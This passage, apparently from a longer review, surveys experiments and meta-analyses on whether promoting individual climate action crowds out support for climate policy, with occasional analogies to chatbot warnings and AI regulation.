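In the first experiment, conducted in New Zealand, Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown (2022) tested whether thinking about cheap ways to cut emissions reduces support for national climate policy (*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support*). The 1,846 participants owned "lifestyle blocks", which are small rural properties (Landcare Research, *Crowding out*). Some read about the importance of individual action to save energy and reduce waste, and the others did not. Both groups then gave their views on possible national measures, including higher petrol and diesel prices and pest control to protect native wildlife.

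People who had read about individual action supported climate policy less than people who had not, and this is the comparison that matters for a company's notice. As in Japan, the drop in support was larger among those who might seem the most reliable supporters, in this case people who were very worried about climate change.

The message reduced support for climate policy more than support for biodiversity policy. As in the pension experiment, people may have lost interest only in policies that address the problem they had just been thinking about. But higher fuel prices hurt people who live in the countryside and drive everywhere, while pest control costs them little directly, so it is hard to tell whether the climate policy lost more support because it was related to the message or because it was expensive. The pension experiment avoided this difficulty by keeping the tax the same and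 changing the nudge.

In the second experiment, discussed earlier, Palm and colleagues tested actual recommendations in a survey of 1,915 people on Mechanical Turk. They varied the source of the information and whether participants saw recommendations for voluntary changes in behaviour or for new laws. Recommendations to change behaviour lowered willingness to act and to support pro-climate candidates, whoever the information came from. They also weakened belief that climate change is speeding up and reduced trust in climate scientists.

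The appeal clearly backfired, but this looks more like resentment than like the Japanese result, because participants also turned against the personal changes and some of the science behind them.

Support for a candidate also differs from support for a policy. A voter might reject a candidate who reminds her of an irritating lecture but still favour a carbon tax, or oppose the tax but vote for the candidate because of health care. The result is relevant to demand for policy, but the experiment measured willingness to support candidates, not actual votes.

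Raimi mentions a third experiment, in which promoting plastic recycling to college students reduced their support for a campus nature-preserve fund. Raimi attributes this to the two being dissimilar, yet an unrelated nudge did no harm in the pension experiment. The results may differ because people think of both recycling and nature reserves as helping "the environment" and feel that they have contributed to it. Pensions and carbon emissions have no such obvious link.

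### Teaching people which personal actions matter

A lesson about effective personal action can also have political side effects. Goldwert, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, surveyed 3,895 Americans about 21 personal actions, ranging from changing light bulbs to skipping a transatlantic flight or not getting a dog. They also asked about five collective actions:

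- voting for pro-climate candidates
- attending a climate march
- leaving a bank that invests in fossil fuels
- donating to an environmental nonprofit
- promoting climate action at work

Participants first said how committed they were to each of the 26 actions. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups. The first group guessed how the 21 personal actions ranked in reducing emissions and saw the correct answer after each guess. The second only read the correct information, and the third did an unrelated task. Afterward, everyone rated their commitments again.

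Participants had overrated recycling and efficient appliances and underrated avoiding flights. The lessons made their beliefs more accurate and increased their commitment to the more effective personal actions. But compared with the group that did the unrelated task, people who received either lesson became less committed to collective actions such as voting and marching.

This experiment has advantages over the others. The sample was large, the comparison group read nothing about climate solutions, and the researchers recorded people's commitments before and after. Commitment to collective action is also closer to policy demand than agreement with a survey item is. But only some of the five collective actions aim to change the law. Leaving a bank over its investments puts pressure on a company, much as cancelling ChatGPT does, and a donation to a nonprofit might pay for lobbying or for planting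 trees. A fall in commitment across the five therefore doesn't measure how much demand for legislation fell.

The result also complicates the advice to tell people the truth about how much personal action achieves, because Goldwert and colleagues gave participants accurate information and commitment to collective action still fell. But they ranked personal actions only against one another, so a participant could learn that skipping a flight cuts emissions more than recycling does without learning how either compares with voting. In Experiment 4 of the carbon-tax series, by contrast, participants learned that the nudge would make little difference to overall emissions.

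Flights and votes can be compared only roughly, but Stanford University's article on the study cites a 2021 estimate that one vote in a recent Canadian national election could be more than 20 times as effective as skipping a long flight. If the lesson had included voting, participants might have finished it more committed to politics. The study's senior author, Madalina Vlasceanu, called the loss of commitment to collective action "a problem" and said researchers would need to design better lessons to avoid it.

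The closest equivalent in AI would be a literacy course that teaches pupils to check sources, protect their data and choose the right chatbot, but doesn't mention what companies or governments could do. Goldwert and colleagues' result gives some reason to add a lesson on regulation to such a course. It doesn't show that AI courses reduce political engagement, because many American adults already think of climate change as a political issue, while a pupil in her first AI class may have no political commitment for the course to weaken.

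### How much the experiments jointly establish

Experiments in Japan, New Zealand and the United States show that focusing people on individual action, or offering them an easy policy as well as a costly one, can lower the support or commitment they express shortly afterwards. The experiments used different treatments, so a quirk of one questionnaire is unlikely to explain all the results. Raimi recommends ways to avoid these effects, but also says they are often small.

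The experiments provide much less evidence about how long such effects last. Goldwert and colleagues surveyed participants again after a week. People still had more accurate beliefs about personal actions, but the overall shift in commitment towards the more effective ones was no longer significant. However, people who had guessed the rankings remained more committed to the actions they had underrated. If commitment to collective action recovers within a week, a lesson would have a political effect mainly on people who were about to vote or march.

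A brief exposure in a survey could also understate the effect of messages in everyday life. ChatGPT users see a reminder to check its answers every time they open the app. The repetition might gradually convince them that catching errors is their job, or they might soon stop noticing the reminder. A survey that measures people's views a few minutes after a single message can't distinguish between these possibilities.

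Most of the outcomes were also answers to hypothetical questions, and none of the studies counted votes cast or letters sent to a legislature. In the carbon-tax experiments people pretended to be policymakers, and in Goldwert and colleagues' study they stated commitments they could freely make or withdraw. The donation choice in *Costly Distractions* is closer to real political behaviour, but participants were choosing which kind of organisation to fund, and the comparison group had read about systemic reform.

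## Which studies found no loss of support, or a gain?

Other researchers have looked for the same fall in support without finding it, and in a few experiments support for policy rose. The evidence also includes a survey that followed Australians for four years, two analyses that pool dozens of experiments, and research on plastic-bag charges. Much of this work measures donations or everyday habits rather than support for a law, so it is weaker evidence about policy support than the number of studies suggests.

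### Adding the missing control group

*Costly Distractions* had no control group. Ghasemi and colleagues ran similar experiments in Iran and Australia, and one experiment included a group that read about neither individual nor systemic measures.

In the first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated the effectiveness of ten climate measures. Some rated eight individual measures, such as lifestyle changes, and two systemic ones, such as regulations. Others rated two individual and eight systemic measures, or five of each. In the second experiment, 624 Australian adults rated eight individual measures, rated eight systemic ones or took a science quiz. These measures all concerned energy, because the researchers expected crowding out to be most likely where an individual measure and a policy overlapped.

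Participants then gave their views on policies such as carbon taxes, on whether society needed major changes, and on how responsible governments and individuals were for dealing with climate change. The mix of measures they had rated did not significantly affect any of these answers in any of the three samples.

The second experiment is more useful for judging a company's notice because it included the quiz group. But with about 200 people in each group, it could easily have missed a small fall in support. Participants also only rated measures, and nobody asked them to change their own behaviour.

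The Australian adults already held beliefs that should make crowding out more likely. They rated individual and systemic measures as about equally effective, and on average thought individual solutions "somewhat" reduced the need for systemic ones. Rating eight individual measures in a row did not significantly strengthen the second belief.

However, Ghasemi and colleagues also found that, among the same adults, those who reported seeing relatively more individual solutions in daily life were slightly less supportive of climate policy (β = −0.13, p = 0.006). Support was 0.13 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of additional exposure, and exposure accounted for less than 2% of the variation in support. Individual solutions could be crowding out support too slowly for an experiment to detect. But people who follow climate politics probably hear more about climate laws and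 also like them more, which would produce the same correlation. Adults who reported seeing relatively more individual solutions were also less likely to think that such solutions could replace systemic ones (β = −0.18), which is the opposite of what perceived sufficiency predicts.

Among the Iranians and the students, people with more faith in individual action tended to support climate policy more. They also tended to hold individuals more responsible relative to the government, so a researcher who had measured only responsibility might have concluded that faith in individual action was bad for climate policy.

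### Reminding people of what they have done

Werfel's checklist of energy-saving actions lowered support for a carbon tax in Japan. In *Moderating spillover*, Sparkman, Attari and Weber tested a similar checklist on Americans to find out when it has this effect. In their first study, of 3,182 participants, some ticked off which of 13 common energy-saving actions they took, such as turning off fans when they left a room. Others did the same, then wrote a sentence or two connecting the actions to "your values and who you are". A control group did neither.

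Everyone then read about a state carbon tax of $50 per ton, to be paid either by individuals, costing the average consumer about $60 a month, or by polluting industries such as cement. A second study, with 1,599 participants, used only the version that taxed individuals and asked about values in more depth. The table shows the difference in support between each group and its matching control group, in standard deviations.

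| Study | Who would pay the tax | What people did first | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals | Checklist | −0.16 |
| 1 | Individuals | Checklist and values | −0.06 (not significant) |
| 1 | Industry | Checklist | −0.04 (not significant) |
| 2 | Individuals | Checklist | −0.09 (not significant) |
| 2 | Individuals | Checklist and fuller questions on values | +0.17 |

In the second study, 49.8% of the control group supported the tax, compared with 45% of those who only filled in a checklist and 57% of those who also reflected on why they acted. Sparkman and colleagues correctly describe the checklist result as a failure to replicate the significant fall in their first study, but both estimates are negative and fairly close. Together, they suggest that a checklist alone lowers support by a few percentage points for a tax that individuals would pay.

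People who had ticked the boxes agreed more strongly that the tax was unfair to them because they already did many things to save resources. This complaint differs from perceived sufficiency. Over 85% of participants in the first study said that tackling climate change required both lifestyle and policy changes, and the checklist did not alter that figure. They apparently still thought the problem needed a policy, but objected to being taxed on top of what they already did.

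If fairness is the main issue, who pays matters a great deal. In the first study's control groups, support was almost one standard deviation higher when industry would pay than when individuals would, a difference about six times as large as the effect of the checklist. By the same logic, reminding people of how carefully they use chatbots should turn them against limits on users more than against testing rules for AI companies.

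There are reasons to be cautious about the rise in support among people who reflected on their values. In the first study, about a third of those asked about their values mentioned money, and thrifty people have a good reason to oppose a tax. For the second study, the researchers therefore asked why people saved energy "besides saving money", and added questions about their identity and how people in society should be. Some participants may have felt awkward about rejecting a climate policy just after writing that they cared about the planet. The gain also came from an exercise that few real messages include. A notice telling users to check a chatbot's answers mostly appeals to self-interest, so the participants who mentioned money in the first study may be the better guide to its effects.

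Karine Lacroix and colleagues ran three surveys in 2021 and 2022 with a total of 5,935 American adults. According to the Institute for Public Relations' summary, *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior*, reminding people of their past climate-friendly behaviour did not reduce their willingness to take collective action. The reminders increased support for a carbon tax paid by companies and had no effect on support for one paid by individuals.

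The reminders also made people more likely to think they had already done enough, and strengthened their sense of being environmentalists. The first effect should reduce support for policy and the second should increase it, so willingness to act collectively may have stayed the same because the two roughly cancelled out. In that case, a message that made people feel they had done enough without strengthening their sense of being environmentalists could still reduce that support. The researchers also found that messages directly encouraging collective action might promote it better than reminders of personal behaviour.

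### When people act before they are asked

In other experiments, researchers got people to do something new and then watched what they did next. The reminders, by contrast, were about things people had already done.

Carrico, Raimi and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, asked participants to eat less red meat, for either environmental or health reasons, and later gave them a chance to donate to an environmental organisation. People who had cut down for their health were less likely to donate than a control group. The researchers found no evidence of this effect among those who had cut down for the environment. Acting for the environment increased people's concern about it, and more concerned people were more likely to donate.

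This experiment, which Ghasemi and colleagues cite as evidence against crowding out, is weaker evidence than it sounds. *More green than gray?* (Geiger, Brick and colleagues, 2021), a pooled analysis of spillover experiments, puts the difference in donations from the control group at −0.25 standard deviations for the environmental group and −0.48 for the health group. The environmental group therefore probably gave less than the control group, but the difference was too uncertain for Carrico and colleagues to count it as a finding.

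Asking someone to act and the act itself can have different effects, which most experiments can't separate. Picard and Banerjee (2026), in *Unpacking the side effects of social norm nudges*, separated them by having 2,775 English meat-eaters choose hypothetical meals from restaurant menus, then offering them a chance to give to environmental charities. Some participants first saw a message that promoted vegetarian food using social norms, meaning what other people do or approve of. Separately, the researchers varied how prominently the menus displayed the vegetarian dishes. Displaying a dish prominently attracts more orders without putting moral pressure on the customer, so the researchers could measure the effect of choosing the dish by itself.

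Choosing a vegetarian meal made people slightly more likely to donate. But the message reduced donations among people whom a statistical model classified as trying to follow the norm, the same group the message had persuaded to order more vegetarian food. Picard and Banerjee suggest that people who act because of social pressure come to see themselves as less committed to the environment. The researchers identified this group in an exploratory analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, a personal act might leave political support unchanged, or even increase it, while the appeal that prompted the act reduces it. Similarly, telling people to check a chatbot's answers could weaken their support for institutional action even if checking the answers does not.

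*Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a much closer measure of demand for policy than donations to an environmental charity. The researchers ran it in the weeks before a Swiss referendum in June 2023 on a law to cut the country's net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050. Voters had narrowly rejected an earlier climate law two years before, and support for the new one fell from 72% to 63% in polls during the campaign, so supporters had good reason to make an effort.

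The researchers asked a representative sample of 2,051 people to choose one of two real investment funds for 1,000 Swiss francs (about $1,100). One group saw only ordinary financial information. The other group also learned how the funds performed on climate and that one was a "climate fund". The researchers invested the money for ten randomly chosen participants and promised to pay it out a year later. Everyone then read the main arguments for and against the law and could donate part of their payout to either campaign.

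Labelling the climate fund raised the share of people who chose it from 30% to 76%. The group that saw the label also gave slightly more to the campaign for the law, an average of 35.1 francs compared with 31.2, after subtracting gifts to the opposing campaign. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither was a small rise in people's intention to vote for the law. If green investing had made people feel that they had done their part, the group that saw the label should have given less. Voters later approved the law with 59.1% of the vote.

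This is probably the best experiment on whether a private alternative reduces demand for a law, because the law was real and the donations would go to campaigns for and against it. The main weakness is that participants were investing the researchers' money, so choosing the climate fund involved little sacrifice. Someone who moves her own savings might feel more strongly that she has contributed. The Swiss bank Raiffeisen helped pay for the study, but the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which limits anyone's ability to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

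A larger Swiss experiment may provide a more realistic test. Lichtin's *Do Personal Emission Reduction Choices Influence Climate Policy Support?* describes a survey of 3,457 residents who made trade-offs between ways of cutting their own emissions before giving their views on climate policy. Lichtin presented the design, without results, at a political science conference in 2025.

### Are greener people less political?

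Sparkman and colleagues cite surveys in which people who took personal action for the environment were also more likely to support climate policies and take political action. This held after researchers accounted for demographic differences and past support for policy. Heeb and colleagues report a similar pattern among people who invest sustainably. These findings are the opposite of what one might expect if personal action replaced politics.

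These surveys undermine the stereotype that people buy organic coffee instead of voting, but they don't rule out that personal action crowds out political action. A committed environmentalist may recycle and protest more than her neighbours, yet protest less than she would have if she had never started recycling. Testing that requires following the same people over time.

In *Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?*, Ghasemi and other researchers analysed responses from 2,778 people to an annual climate survey in Australia between 2021 and 2024. Each person took part in at least two of the four years, according to Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026). The survey asked about personal habits such as recycling, cycling to work and eating a greener diet. It also asked about collective actions, such as signing petitions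 and attending demonstrations, and about support for policies such as electric vehicle mandates.

The researchers used a model that separates differences between people from changes within one person. Two imaginary respondents show how this works.

| | Usual number of green habits | Habits in 2022 | Usual number of petitions signed | Petitions in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
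| Ben | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Amira has more green habits than Ben and signs more petitions, so comparing them shows a positive link between habits and politics. But each of them took up two extra habits in 2022 and signed their usual number of petitions in 2023, so there is no link within each person. Amira might have signed three petitions in 2023 instead of her usual four if the new habits had crowded out politics, or five if they had drawn her further in.

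The model, called a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, does this for everyone at once. It estimates each person's usual level of each activity (the random intercept), then tests whether being above or below that level in one year predicts being above or below the usual level of something else in the next. Anything about a person that stays the same throughout, such as her upbringing or settled values, affects her usual level, so it drops out of the comparison.

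The study found that in any given year, people with more green habits took more collective action and were more supportive of climate policy. But a change in someone's habits did not reliably predict a change in their collective action or policy support a year later. Anthropocene reports that the researchers also found no effect that built up gradually over several years. The most likely explanation is that both habits and politics reflect values people already have.

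Lyne's article *Recycling isn't a distraction, but it won't stop climate change either*, published by the lead researchers' university, quotes Ghasemi's colleague Ben Newell as saying that the study contradicts "the strongest version" of the distraction argument. Newell also says the study offers little support for the idea that small lifestyle changes lead people into activism.

Collective action and support for climate policy both declined slightly over the four years, while personal habits stayed fairly stable. People weren't recycling noticeably more, so recycling is unlikely to explain the decline. Ghasemi suggests the rising cost of living as one possible cause.

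The experiments in Japan and New Zealand found the largest falls in support among people who cared most about the problem. The pattern in the Australian data was somewhat similar. Among people who saw climate change as a greater risk, the same-year link between personal habits and policy support was slightly weaker, though their habits were more strongly linked to collective action. The weaker link with policy support may mean only that people who are very worried about climate change support most policies whatever their habits.

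People's habits rarely changed, so the study also has little data for modeling change. The surveys were a year apart and could have missed a brief effect. They didn't ask why people had started a habit, so the data can't be used to distinguish habits that began with a company's advertisement from those that began with a friend's advice.

### Averaging the experiments

Two meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, cover environmental spillover in general. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) found that getting people to do one green thing slightly increased their intention to do another (by 0.17 standard deviations). The average effect was −0.03 on what they did and −0.01 on their support for policy.

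Maki and colleagues' average effect on policy support, the figure most directly relevant to crowding out, is −0.01. An effect of that size would lower support for an evenly divided policy by about half a percentage point, whereas the green-energy nudge experiments found an average fall of about 15 points. However, Maki and colleagues covered research only up to 2017, so their average leaves out those experiments and most of the other work on policy support described here.

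Geiger and colleagues added newer experiments to the analysis, bringing it to 63 effects from 38 studies and 26,613 people. They used Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data favour no effect. The average effect on intentions was 0.15, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from −0.01 to 0.31. The average effect on behaviour was 0.01 (−0.13 to 0.16), and the data strongly favoured no effect.

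Geiger and colleagues didn't include policy support in these numbers. They excluded attitudes and counted only intentions and behaviours, most often saving energy, recycling, using less water and changing diet. Their result is good evidence that someone who starts recycling won't stop turning off the lights, but it is little help in predicting whether she will oppose a carbon tax, which would cost her money and which she might see as somebody else's job.

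The 63 effects behind these averages vary widely, from −1.01 to 2.76 standard deviations, and the most extreme ones come from experiments with fewer than 200 people. Some of these results must be flukes, but others may be real, so an average near zero is compatible with some messages helping and others doing harm. Geiger and colleagues found that positive spillover was most likely when a measure left people free to choose, gave them a reason and appealed to doing what is right.

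### Recycling and plastic-bag charges

Critics say that companies used personal responsibility most successfully in recycling, so experiments on recycling are especially relevant. In *From plastic bottle recycling to policy support* (Truelove, Yeung and colleagues, 2016), some participants recycled a plastic water bottle and then said whether they supported a "green fund". Recycling the bottle had no effect on support among Republicans or independents, but Democrats who recycled it were less supportive of the fund than Democrats in the control group.

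The Democrats who recycled also saw themselves less as environmentalists. That is surprising, since acting on a cause is supposed to strengthen the identity that goes with it. Perhaps recycling one bottle felt too trivial to count and reminded them how little they usually did. The result could also be chance, since it appeared in only one political group.

Supporting a green fund is different from supporting a rule about plastic, and recycling a bottle is different from hearing a company say that recycling is the answer. A direct test would show some people a recycling advertisement and then ask everyone about a deposit law or a limit on packaging. None of the studies described here did that, which is a serious gap because the historical argument depends heavily on such advertisements.

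Wales introduced a charge of five pence per single-use plastic bag in 2011, followed by Scotland in 2014 and England in October 2015. For *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior and Increased Support*, Thomas, Sautkina and colleagues (2019) surveyed people in all three countries one month before the English charge began, then one month and six months after. Of the 3,066 people who started, 1,230 completed all three surveys. People who disliked the charge were no more likely to drop out than those who favoured it.

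The researchers also recorded the bags of 3,764 shoppers outside supermarkets in Bristol, England, and Cardiff, Wales. In Bristol, the share of shoppers using single-use plastic bags fell from 55% in July 2015 to 21% a year later. In Cardiff, where the charge was already four years old, the share went from 17% to 18%. People of all ages and incomes changed their habits at a similar rate, even though five pence means little to a wealthy shopper. Interviewees said the charge had made them think ahead, and many now kept reusable bags in the car.

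Support for the charge in England rose within a month of its introduction and did not fall back. In an earlier study, published in 2013, Poortinga and colleagues surveyed separate groups before and after the Welsh charge began and found that support, already high, had also increased. However, when England introduced its charge, support also rose in Wales and Scotland, where nothing had changed for shoppers. News coverage of the English charge may therefore explain part of the rise in England too.

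Thomas and colleagues then looked at support for three other possible charges. English respondents whose support for the bag charge rose by one point on a five-point scale tended to become 0.23 points more supportive of a charge on plastic water bottles and 0.22 points more supportive of one on excessive packaging. These links were almost as strong after six months. There was no link with higher fuel duty, which suggests that these people had not simply become more tolerant of environmental charges in general.

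People who became more supportive of the bag charge also became more supportive of other waste charges, which the researchers call "policy spillover". This does not prove that one change caused the other, because something else, such as a television report about plastic in the sea, could have caused both. But support for a bottle charge rose among these people, and it would probably have fallen if bringing their own bags had made them feel that they had done enough about plastic.

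Bag charges have done less to change other green habits. In the data Geiger and colleagues collected, the effect on other behaviours was between −0.01 and 0.05 standard deviations in the 2013 research on Wales. It was 0.03 in a 2016 study of 17,636 people, about two-thirds of everyone in the meta-analysis. Shoppers who started carrying reusable bags did not become noticeably greener in other ways, so the change in opinion about waste charges probably did not depend on broader lifestyle changes.

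A compulsory charge may have changed what individuals did, but it is institutional action because the government set the price and required shops to collect it. The bag-charge research therefore shows how one rule might increase support for others, but it can't show what would have happened if supermarkets had instead put up posters asking customers to bring their own bags. For AI, the equivalent would be a small, visible rule that people grew used to and came to like, such as a compulsory label on AI-generated images. If opinion followed the same pattern, they might then be more supportive of a rule about labelling chatbots. The fuel duty result suggests that they would not necessarily become more supportive of a law about something as different as testing models before release.

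## Why do the studies disagree, and does the wording of the message matter?

Researchers who found that support fell mostly ran different experiments from those who found that it didn't. They gave participants different things to read or do and measured different outcomes, as the table shows for the main climate studies.

| Study | Country | What participants saw or did | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
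|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werfel | Japan | Ticked off energy-saving actions | No checklist | Support for a carbon tax | Fell |
| Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein | US | Could also choose a green-energy nudge, or considered it first | Tax alone, or tax first | Choice of policies | Fell by 8 to 19 points |
| Hagmann and colleagues | US | Read about individual measures | Read about systemic measures | Own policy ideas, responsibility, donations | Shifted towards individuals |
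| Knook and colleagues | New Zealand | Read that individual action matters | No such text | Ratings of national policies | Fell |
| Goldwert and colleagues | US | Learned which personal actions cut emissions most | Unrelated task | Commitment to vote, march and so on | Fell |
| Sparkman and colleagues | US | Ticked off energy-saving actions | No checklist | Support for a carbon tax | Small fall or none; rose when people also reflected on values in depth |
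| Lacroix and colleagues | US | Recalled past green behaviour | No reminder | Willingness to act collectively, support for a carbon tax | No fall; rose for a tax on companies |
| Ghasemi and colleagues | Australia | Rated individual measures | Science quiz, or rated systemic measures | Ratings of climate policies | No significant change |
| Heeb and colleagues | Switzerland | Chose between funds, one labelled as green | Same funds, no label | Donations to a referendum campaign | No significant change |
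| Four-year panel survey | Australia | Changed their own habits | Their usual habits | Collective action and policy support a year later | No reliable link |

Two pairs of studies come close to testing the same thing. In the first pair, the checklist experiments, support fell by probably six or seven points in Werfel's study and by about five in Sparkman and colleagues' second study, so the results differ much more in statistical significance than in size. The results of the second pair do conflict, because Ghasemi and colleagues adapted the method of *Costly Distractions* and could not reproduce its effect.

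They suggest that Americans and Japanese may be more prone than Australians and Iranians to zero-sum thinking, the assumption that backing one measure leaves less room for another. But nationality can't be the main explanation, because the American studies alone include falls, null results and rises.

### Testing the explanations

The largest falls in support came from the only experiments in which people chose policies as if they were in government. People in that role may feel they have to choose between a tax and a nudge, even when the rules allow both. This could explain why the falls were so large, but not why support fell at all, since it also fell in Japan and New Zealand, where participants had no second policy to choose. Offering a second policy is also not enough on its own to reduce support. When Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein offered a pension nudge alongside the carbon tax, support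 for the tax did not fall.

Ghasemi and colleagues offer a narrower explanation for why their results conflict with those of *Costly Distractions*. Participants in *Costly Distractions* wrote down their own policy ideas before judging who was responsible, whereas Ghasemi and colleagues didn't ask for ideas. Those ideas may have reflected what participants had just read and then influenced their judgement. An experiment that randomly assigned the writing task could show whether this explanation is right, but its results wouldn't apply to the carbon-tax experiments, which had no such task.

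Whether people see signs of progress explains more of the differences in the table. Raimi notes that Werfel's effect was strongest among people who thought voluntary savings had made sufficient progress towards climate goals. Japan's energy-saving campaign also had an obvious goal, avoiding blackouts, so participants could easily believe it had worked. Support for the tax recovered when people were told that the green-energy nudge would achieve very little. Ghasemi and colleagues asked participants to rate how effective each measure was, which may have led them to notice that some were weak. Lacroix's surveys fit this explanation less well, because reminders did make people feel they had done enough and support still held up.

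Another possible explanation is that firmly held opinions move less, but the evidence for it is poor. Swiss voters had heard weeks of argument about their climate law, while few people have a settled view of a $40 carbon tax. Yet graduates of a public policy school, who presumably knew more about carbon taxes than most, changed their answers by 17 points. In Japan and New Zealand, the falls were largest among people who cared most about the problem. Caring about the climate is different from having a firm view on fuel prices, though, so a weaker version of the explanation could still be true.

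Of the four, signs of progress have the best support, because researchers have changed them directly in an experiment.

### How many people a study needs

Some of the disagreement is probably chance. For an experiment that compares the share of people backing a policy in two groups, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

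Suppose a message lowers support from 70% to 65%. The term in square brackets is 0.21 + 0.2275 = 0.4375. Dividing by 0.05² gives 175, and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 1,370 people per group. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many people.

If support starts at 70%, a study with 100 people per group can reliably detect only falls of about 19 points or more. The first carbon-tax experiment was almost exactly this size and found a significant fall, from 70% to 55%, but small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. If the true fall were five points, only about one such study in nine would find a significant fall, and the average fall in those studies would be about 16 points. However, chance is a poor explanation for the whole series, because later experiments with twice as many people found falls of 17 to 19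 points.

Null results from small studies are just as easy to misread. A study with 100 people per group that found no difference would still have a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 13.

Ghasemi and colleagues' Australian experiment used rating scales and had about 208 people per group, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations. It would probably have detected an effect as large as the average in the nudge experiments (0.30), but it could easily have missed one the size of Sparkman's checklist effects (0.16 and 0.09). Its null result is therefore compatible with the checklist studies. The result is hard to reconcile with the nudge experiments unless choosing between policies is different from rating them, which seems likely.

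In research on green behaviour, small studies have found much larger effects than big ones. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies of attempts to change what people do without paying or compelling them. Before any correction, the average effect was 0.34 standard deviations in studies with fewer than 100 people per group, 0.14 in those with 100 to 500, and 0.03 in larger ones. Small studies sometimes use more intensive methods, so exaggeration may not account for the whole gap. A study would need about 40,100 people to reliably detect an effect as small as the average in the largest studies.

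### The argument over the i-frame paper

For years, economists argued about crowding out with almost no data. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein write in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that their experiments began with a 2017 blog post by Richard Thaler, Sunstein's co-author on *Nudge*. Thaler complained that the only reference anyone gave for the worry was a newspaper opinion piece, which Loewenstein had co-written. The three researchers looked for research on either side and found none.

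Chater and Loewenstein later made crowding out part of a broad attack on their own field. Sunstein (2022) replied in *The rhetoric of reaction redux* that critics of nudges were using three stock objections to reform identified by the economist Albert Hirschman. These are that reform will make the problem worse, achieve nothing, or endanger something valuable. Chater and Loewenstein (2022) answered in *The rhetoric of reaction, extended* that companies rely on a fourth, "Blaming the Individual". Their examples include the British slogans "please drink responsibly" and, for gamblers, "when the fun stops, stop". They also said they would welcome any nudge that worked without reducing support for larger reforms.

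This exchange settles very little, because an objection that reactionaries like to use can still be correct. Sunstein's later commentary, *The real world of policymaking*, is more useful because it challenges the evidence. Sunstein, who worked on more than 2,000 regulations in the American government, argues that officials make rules through a complicated process, and that surveys can't show that fuel-economy labels weaken support for fuel-economy mandates within it, or that graphic warnings on cigarette packets weaken support for smoking bans. "Nothing follows from those surveys," he writes. He thinks it more plausible that an individual measure alerts officials to a problem and leads them to do more.

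That goes too far, because the surveys are evidence about public opinion, even if they reveal little about how officials behave. Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, point out that Sunstein often relies on surveys himself. But they overstate their case when they describe the studies they reviewed as "all showing large and highly statistically significant crowd-out effects". In Loewenstein's own carbon-tax series, three of the seven comparisons involving the green-energy nudge were not statistically significant.

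Chater and Loewenstein also quote a 2021 passage in which Sunstein wrote that people had long thought an economic incentive, perhaps a tax, was the best way to reduce environmental harm. He then described automatic enrolment in green energy as "potentially promising". They read him as offering this nudge instead of a carbon tax. Sunstein may have meant it as an addition to a tax, and a minister could read the passage either way.

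Michael Hallsworth of the Behavioural Insights Team (the Nudge Unit) objected that the distinction between i-frame and s-frame "holds up poorly under scrutiny". He and others added that behavioural scientists had been helping governments design taxes and laws all along. The first objection also matters for the experiments. If researchers can't classify measures reliably, the results of a study comparing "individual" with "systemic" measures may partly reflect how the researchers labelled them.

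Other commentators argued that individual measures can build support for systemic ones. Newell and colleagues gave the example of carbon-footprint calculators. There is little evidence that these reduce anyone's emissions, but they might show people how personal actions add up, and so motivate support for environmental policy. Chater and Loewenstein accept that such effects "very likely do" occur, but they worry that politicians hoping to avoid harder decisions have "overbought" nudges.

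Chater and Loewenstein's least disputed point, which doesn't depend on any claim about psychology, is that a researcher who spends a year testing reminder letters can't spend it studying a tax. They have since called for behavioural scientists to rely less on randomised trials and learn more from history, comparisons between countries and natural experiments, in which a policy changes in one place but not in a similar one.

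The dispute stems from a disagreement about why social problems last. Chater and Loewenstein think the solutions are often well known and that powerful interests block them. On that view, anything that gives politicians an excuse for delay is harmful. Sunstein thinks they underrate trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. If he is right, a modest measure is worth adopting while the argument continues. Better experiments on crowding out would do little to settle this disagreement.

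### Wording that protects support for policy

The two camps come closest to agreeing on how messages should be worded. Chater and Loewenstein think nudges distract people unless promoters are very clear about how little nudges achieve. Ghasemi and colleagues, who found no crowding out, also warn against exaggerating what individual measures can do or presenting them as substitutes for policy. Anthropocene's report on the four-year Australian survey similarly says advocates needn't worry "as long as those small, individual efforts aren't presented as the whole solution". The survey didn't test that condition, because it recorded people's habits and not the messages they had heard.

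Raimi turned the advice into four guidelines for anyone who wants to promote climate-friendly behaviour without losing support for policy:

- Ask for a few specific behaviours that make a large difference.
- Be accurate about how much they achieve.
- Choose behaviours that people see as similar to the policy.
- Present the behaviour and the policy as steps towards the same larger goal.

The guideline on accuracy has the best evidence, and being honest about the green-energy nudge apparently did not reduce support for the nudge. Raimi suggests a chart showing that insulating an attic saves more energy than turning off lights, and that a carbon tax would do more than either. The comparison with the carbon tax is the important one, and Goldwert and colleagues' lessons on personal action did not include it.

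Asking people to adopt high-impact behaviours is sensible, but it doesn't prevent crowding out. As Raimi acknowledges, it mainly ensures some benefit to the climate even if support for policy falls somewhat.

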